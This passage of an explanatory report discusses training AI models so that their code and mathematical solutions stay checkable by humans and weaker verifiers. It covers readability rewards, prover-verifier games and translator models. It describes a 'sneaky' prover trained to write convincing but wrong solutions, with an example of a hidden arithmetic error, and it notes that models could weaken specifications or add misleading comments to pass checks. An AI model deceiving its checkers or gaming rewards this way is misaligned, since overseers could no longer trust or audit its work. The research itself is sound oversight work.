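| LLM judge's score, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| HumanEval+ | 96.1% | 94.0% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
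| Contests after the training cutoff | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.1% | 23.0% | 24.1% | 22.8% |

Code from the trained models had 13.59 and 14.93 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than single attempts by the original models. More than half of each reduction came from choosing among four programs. Training accounted for the remaining 6.30 and 6.69 issues, well beyond the margins of error of about 2.

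The tool that counted these issues also used reports from the analyzers behind the reward, so the counts are not fully independent of the reward. Other measures changed much less. Compared with best-of-n, the difference in Cognitive Complexity was within the margin of error for both models. Two LLM judges from different companies rated the smaller model's code higher after training, but neither found a clear difference for the larger one.

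Human ratings rose by only 0.07 points on a five-point scale compared with best-of-n, with a margin of error of about 0.26, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.33. The ratings pooled both models and came from Kadam and an engineer at his company, neither of whom knew which technique had produced each program. Agreement between the two was moderate. They rated readability and maintainability rather than looking for planted faults, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that auditors could catch more mistakes.

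The results for correctness are also mixed. On HumanEval+, the larger model's score fell by 7.7 points compared with a single attempt, or about 13 of the 164 problems. The smaller model's score rose by 3.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The larger model's score fell at least as much when Kadam instead trained it to imitate clean solutions or to learn from pairs of better and worse ones, so the drop was not specific to reinforcement learning with the combined reward.

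Kadam suggests that the loss may have appeared on this benchmark because the original model had seen the problems during its earlier training, or because its score was already so high that it could hardly rise. On programming contests held after the models' training cutoffs, neither model's score changed by more than the margin of error, but that margin was about six points. For the larger model, the comparison with best-of-n is consistent with anything from solving about a quarter fewer problems to solving almost a fifth more.

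### Revising code with an analyzer

Kadam also tested the loop mentioned earlier, in which a model revises its code in response to analyzer warnings. The model received up to three warnings at a time, and a script kept the revision only if it still passed the examples in the problem description and produced fewer warnings. On four models, the loop left 7.5 to 10.5 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than best-of-n did with the same maximum number of calls.

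Yet across the four models, the main LLM judge rated the revised code 0.17 to 0.54 points lower than the best-of-n code, even though the best-of-n code had many more reported issues. Best-of-n used the same number of calls to generate several programs and choose among them. The second judge also rated the revised code lower for three of the models. Human ratings were 0.14 points lower, which is within the margin of error. The main judge scored the revised code higher than a single attempt for three of the four models, so the loop did not necessarily make the original code worse.

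The loop sometimes reduced correctness despite the check on examples. Compared with a single attempt, HumanEval+ scores fell by 5 to 10 points for three models and rose by 3.6 points for the weakest. On the recent contests, no model showed a clear change. But Claude Opus 5.5 lost about nine points on DeepSWE, whose tasks came out after its training cutoff, so the losses were not limited to problems a model might have seen before.

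### Whether readability costs correctness

These experiments do not show that rewarding readability lowers correctness. Yao and colleagues found little or no loss when they added an analyzer to a test-based reward, and on HumanEval+ one of Kadam's two models improved while the other got worse. A moderate loss is still possible, because Kadam's intervals on new problems are wide. The gate calculation also shows why training might produce a model with a lower pass rate if the readability bonus is large enough.

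The experiments also don't show that the rewards help people understand code. The reduction in analyzer issues is large and appeared on both of Kadam's models, but the human ratings barely changed. If the only real change is a cleaner analyzer report, it wouldn't justify even a small loss of correctness for an auditor.

Kadam is the study's only author, his employer funded it, and all the other raters were his colleagues, so an independent replication would be valuable. It should also include a model trained on tests alone. Kadam's study had no such model, so its results cannot separate the effect of the analyzer in the reward from that of further training. Yao and colleagues made that comparison, but without human readers.

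## Training a model to satisfy a weaker checker

A readability score can reward code for looking clear even if nobody can find its faults. Another approach is to reward a model for solutions that a weaker model can judge correctly, in the hope that people will be able to judge them too. OpenAI tested this on school mathematics in 2024. People could check the trained model's solutions about as well as the starting model's, but the trained model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers. Later researchers have tried to avoid that loss by having the problem solved first and the solution rewritten afterwards. The same idea could work for code, but nobody appears to have tested whether it helps people audit programs.

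### Training only for correct answers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) illustrates the problem with a very efficient but obscure sorting program, although its experiments used grade-school word problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first took a model from the GPT-4 family that had already learned from human-written derivations and trained it with a reward that depended only on whether its final answer was right, much like a test-only reward for code. The training also included a small KL penalty.

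The solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions were reaching the maximum length.

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements, including those of solutions from the models described below.

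In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people judged the trained model's solutions more slowly and made nearly twice as many errors as with less optimised solutions. Both effects were stronger on questions that the model could not reliably solve. The results give overall accuracy rather than the false approval rate, so it is unclear how many of the extra errors were approvals of incorrect solutions.

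Some of the drop may be due to length alone, because a person with 45 seconds may not finish reading a long solution. The choice of problems could also have contributed. Kirchner and colleagues left out problems for which they had only correct or only incorrect solutions. A more accurate model gets many easy problems right every time, so if they applied this rule to each model separately, the trained model's remaining problems would have been harder.

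The result also applies more directly to a model's reasoning than to its programs. In this experiment, people checked the same text the model used to work out its answer, and solving a question in several ways may have helped it reach the right one. A code model can reason before it writes the program, so it can benefit from long, untidy reasoning without putting any of it in the code.

Rewarding correct answers can make reasoning easier or harder to check, depending on the task. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of reasoning problem. They removed the answer from the model's reasoning and asked another model to work it out, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as self-contained if both attempts gave the same answer. The share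 of self-contained reasoning fell on 17 of the 40 tasks, and it rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. The study had no human participants.

### A game between provers and a verifier

To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller verifier, which scores them. They define checkability by two properties:

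- Completeness: for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Soundness is also stricter than a low false approval rate on a model's ordinary mistakes, because it covers solutions written to deceive. These ideas come from the theory of interactive proofs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. People and language models cannot do that, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for a verifier that accepted most correct solutions and was hard to fool.

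They divided the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones. Each round of the game had three steps:

1. The verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learned to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover trained with reinforcement learning in two roles, which it received at random. In the "helpful" role, the reward favoured correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it favoured incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.
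3. The researchers added the new solutions, including those that had fooled the verifier, to the data for training the next verifier.

Both models restarted from their original state each round, so only the collection of solutions carried over. By contrast, the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment never changed, so the model could keep using whatever passed them.

The main reward starts from a relative score, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for all the solutions that the prover wrote for that problem in that role. A solution with a relative score of zero or less receives −1, whether or not it is correct. Above zero, the reward equals the relative score if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and minus the relative score if it does not. Here is an invented example with four solutions:

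| Solution | Verifier's score | Relative score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, incorrect | 2.0 | +1.25 | −1.25 | +1.25 |
| B, correct | 1.0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| C, correct | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| D, incorrect | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, solution C is correct but receives the same reward as the incorrect solution D, because the verifier scored neither as convincing. If B had been incorrect, its reward would have been −0.25, still higher than C's. The reward can therefore be higher for a mildly convincing wrong answer than for an unconvincing right one, which may be one reason the game reduced accuracy.

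Kirchner and colleagues also tried a gated reward, similar to the gates in the previous section. A solution that suited its role received the verifier's score, and any other solution received a fixed penalty. This worked less well, as the sneaky prover did not consistently need more training steps to fool the verifier from one round to the next. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. They did not test this version on people.

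Kirchner and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the game to work. They prove that if the verifier commits to its scores first and the provers respond as well as possible, the stable outcomes are the ones with both completeness and soundness. If the verifier would accept some incorrect solution, the sneaky prover could always gain by writing it. But the proof assumes provers that can write any solution to any problem, and training real models is not guaranteed to reach a stable outcome.

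The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier, and its tricks became subtler. In an early solution, it discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives instead of calculating how many glasses were left. A later solution was for a problem in which two people split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, at $50 for a gallon that covers 400 square feet. The solution was orderly, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the total came to four gallons instead of three and each person's share to $100 instead of $75.

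### How weak the verifier should be

The game worked similarly when training the verifier took between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to read. The verifier also did not become harder to fool.

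Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They could not rule out that these sizes would work with other training settings. Within the useful range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers also trained separate provers only to deceive. A verifier a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack after the first round, but some attacks still fooled a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fifth round.

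Choosing a verifier for code would be harder, because the skills needed to check it vary more. A small model might easily follow the compressed leap-year function but struggle with a long program that an experienced programmer would find easy. The same code would need to be hard for both the verifier and people, which a model's size alone cannot guarantee.

### The legibility tax

By the end of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. The helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap between the two trained models a legibility tax.

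Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, read the two accuracies from the original study as about 60% and 80%, so the tax was roughly 20 percentage points. OpenAI says the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness, which would put the starting model at about 40%:

| Model | Problems solved (approximate) | How well people judged its solutions |
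|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | Well |
| Trained only for correct answers | 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Helpful prover after the game | 60% | About as well as the starting model's |

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the tax, because their model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. A model that could reason freely and then write a clear solution might lose less accuracy, or none. The same model also played both the helpful and sneaky provers, with different instructions for each. Its accuracy in the helpful role often fell near the end of a round, perhaps because training it for the sneaky role interfered.

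The comparison may also make the game look better than it was. The researchers could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. If that model had solved 60% of the problems and people had checked its solutions as accurately as those from the game, the game would have had no advantage. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged this option but knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

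There is less evidence that the game protects people from deliberate deception. In the main test, people judged only the helpful prover's solutions, including its unintended mistakes. People judged the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot. Ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, with a minute for each solution. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, which suggests that the tricks became harder to spot. Tiredness could also explain the fall, but practice could not, because it should have raised their accuracy.

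The pilot also tested a prover trained only to convince the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. People got no better at judging those solutions over the rounds. This result has the same weakness, but it gives some reason to doubt that training a prover to convince a verifier is enough to make its solutions legible.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find the answer and another to explain it, and Kim and Lee tested a version of this. Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution to make it easier to check and had to keep the solver's answer. They call a translation faithful if its answer matches the solver's.

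The translator also had a sneaky role, in which it saw the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. In the faithful role, it received a reward of −2 if it changed the solver's answer or wrote a solution that the verifier found less convincing than average. The reward for a more convincing solution was positive if the solver was right and negative if the solver was wrong, to discourage the translator from making wrong answers look good.

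Kim and Lee used a seven-billion-parameter model, Llama 2, for the solver and the translator, and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. All are old and small by current standards. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
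| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely changed. Keeping it was easy because the translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and a direction to end with it. Kim and Lee did not test the more important question of whether the translation helped people check the answer.

One of Kim and Lee's examples raises doubts because the faithful translator's solution leaves out a step that a reader needs. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, then added 42 to get 168. Kim and Lee describe the translator's version after eight rounds as getting "straight to the point", but it stated the 42, calculated the 126 and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

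The sneaky translator's solution from the same round had the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. Because the steps match, a reader has to return to the question and finish the calculation to tell which solution is right. Readers of the compressed leap-year function have to do similar work.

The comparison with the original game is also uneven. The solver could work through a problem before the translator wrote anything, while the prover in the original game had to produce its final solution straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of the prover's low score. A fairer comparison would let that prover reason privately first.

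### Training with a weaker partner

A weaker model can also help write a solution instead of judging it. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) introduced a method in which a strong model and a weak one take turns writing parts of a solution, and the strong model learns from the joint result. If the strong model writes something that the weak model cannot continue, their answer is more likely to be wrong.

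In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried this on competition mathematics with a four-billion-parameter model. The weak partner was a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. At the start of each word, one of the two was chosen at random to write next, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

On its own, the trained model did about as well as one trained with ordinary GRPO. When it alternated reasoning steps with its weaker partner, it kept 99.8% of its solo success rate (the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts), compared with 94.3% after ordinary training. Adding a penalty to ordinary training to keep the model close to its partner did not achieve the same combination of accuracy and compatibility.

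This suggests that a model's work can stay usable for a weaker model without a measurable legibility tax. But Jiao and colleagues point out that the weaker model may succeed by correcting errors or working partly on its own, without understanding what the stronger one wrote. Their study also had no human readers. In training on code, an earlier copy of the model could write part of each program, which might discourage the model from using names and structures that the copy could not follow. But on hard problems, the weaker copy's mistakes could make most programs fail, leaving the model little to learn from.

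### Turning a working program into a readable one

A developer could train one model to pass tests and another to translate its programs into code that is clear to human readers. Translation could suit code well, because the clear version does not have to show how the first model found the solution. The translation would be faithful if it did the same thing as the original for every input, which is much harder to check than whether two mathematics solutions end with the same number.

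Rerunning the original program's tests is a weak check. Kadam's revision loop used a similar one, and most of the models still lost correctness on HumanEval+.

A better check is to run both programs on many new inputs and compare their outputs. Nobody has to work out the right outputs, because the original program supplies them. Suppose the original is the correct compressed leap-year function and the rewrite is the direct one with 200 in place of 400. The two give different answers for one year in every 400, so a comparison on 1,000 random years would miss the difference about 8% of the time, and a comparison on 5,000 would miss it only about once in 270,000. Comparisons can still miss differences that appear only for very rare inputs. They also have to cover everything that matters about a program, such as the values it returns, its speed and the files it changes.

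An equivalence proof would show that the rewritten program behaves the same as the original on every input. Such proofs are feasible for many short functions, but no method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. A developer could keep the original whenever the checks failed or were inconclusive. Rewriting would then introduce few or no errors if the checks were good, but auditors would still have to read some of the original programs, and these might well be the most complicated ones.

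A faithful rewrite also keeps the original's faults, which is useful if it makes them easier to see. For example, a faithful rewrite of the faulty compressed leap-year function would be the direct version with the same wrong number, where it is easy to see. If the rewriting model corrected the number without reporting it, the rewrite would fail the comparison with the original, and the developer could investigate why.

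These checks do not cover names and comments, which don't affect what most programs do. A rewrite could pass every comparison and still mislead the auditor with a false comment that the code handles all century years. A verifier trained against a sneaky translator could help here, because its training would include many programs whose comments did not match the code.

Sometimes the clear program would be too slow to use. The auditor could then read it while the company ran the fast one, as long as there was strong evidence that the two were equivalent.

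### A proof of 17 million lines and its shorter versions

A recent example from mathematics shows how well this approach can work and what it leaves undone. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

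The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the proof, so nobody had to read its 17 million lines to know it was correct. But Torres observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that these checks do not explain the proof. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

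Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and the readable one has about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition and confirmed that it proves exactly the same five theorems. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that volunteers trying to delete unused code from the original could remove at most about 8% of it. Nearly all of the reduction therefore had to come from rewriting.

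Jay reports that Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to use as few lines as possible, while the readable edition has a clearer structure, documentation and guides. The readable edition is about four times as long, so a reward for short code would have favoured the compact one.

Nobody has published a test of how well people understand even the readable edition, so it does not show that they can follow the argument. Rubinstein has also been writing an account for mathematicians with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen unproved steps, some taken from the Lean proof.

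Rewriting a proof is safer than rewriting most programs. The new proof can use a different argument as long as Lean accepts it and the theorems stay the same. An ordinary program rarely has such a complete statement of what it should do, so a developer has to compare the rewrite with the original. A reader of the Lean proof also already knows that the argument is correct and wants to understand it, whereas an auditor reads a program to find out whether it is correct.

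### The missing experiment on code

No published prover–verifier experiment appears to have measured whether the game makes code more legible. Kirchner and colleagues listed coding as a next step. In the closest experiment, from *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), a weaker language model questions stronger ones to decide whether code is valid. The models learn to discuss existing code, not to write code that is easier to check.

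Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used a formal verifier as the checker. They trained models to write programs together with the notes the verifier needs. On new problems from the DafnyBench benchmark, the share of programs the verifier could prove correct rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. A separate check rejected any program that had changed its specification, since a model could otherwise succeed by making the requirement easier. The training did not reward readable code, and someone still has to check the specification.

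Code that is easy for a formal verifier to check may also differ from code that is easy for people to read. In *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026), language models wrote four versions of a solution to each of 73 tasks, using either loops or recursion (functions that call themselves) and one of two ways of storing data. The verifier proved 154 of the 292 programs correct. It proved at least one version for 49 tasks, but no single style succeeded on more than 44. Whether a verifier can prove a program correct therefore depends partly on the program's structure, and nobody has shown that the same structure makes code easier for people to read.

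An experiment on code could train three versions of one model. The first would train on tests alone, the second in the prover–verifier game, and the third on tests, with a separate model to rewrite its programs. The tests would have to be thorough, because the game uses them to label programs as correct, and a verifier trained on wrong labels would learn to accept faulty code. The verifier would have to judge programs by reading them, since it could otherwise learn to just run a few tests. People would then look for the same planted faults in programs from all three versions, under the same time limit. The researchers should also test an earlier stage of the first version that solves as many problems as the game-trained one, to find out whether the game helps readers more than stopping the training early.
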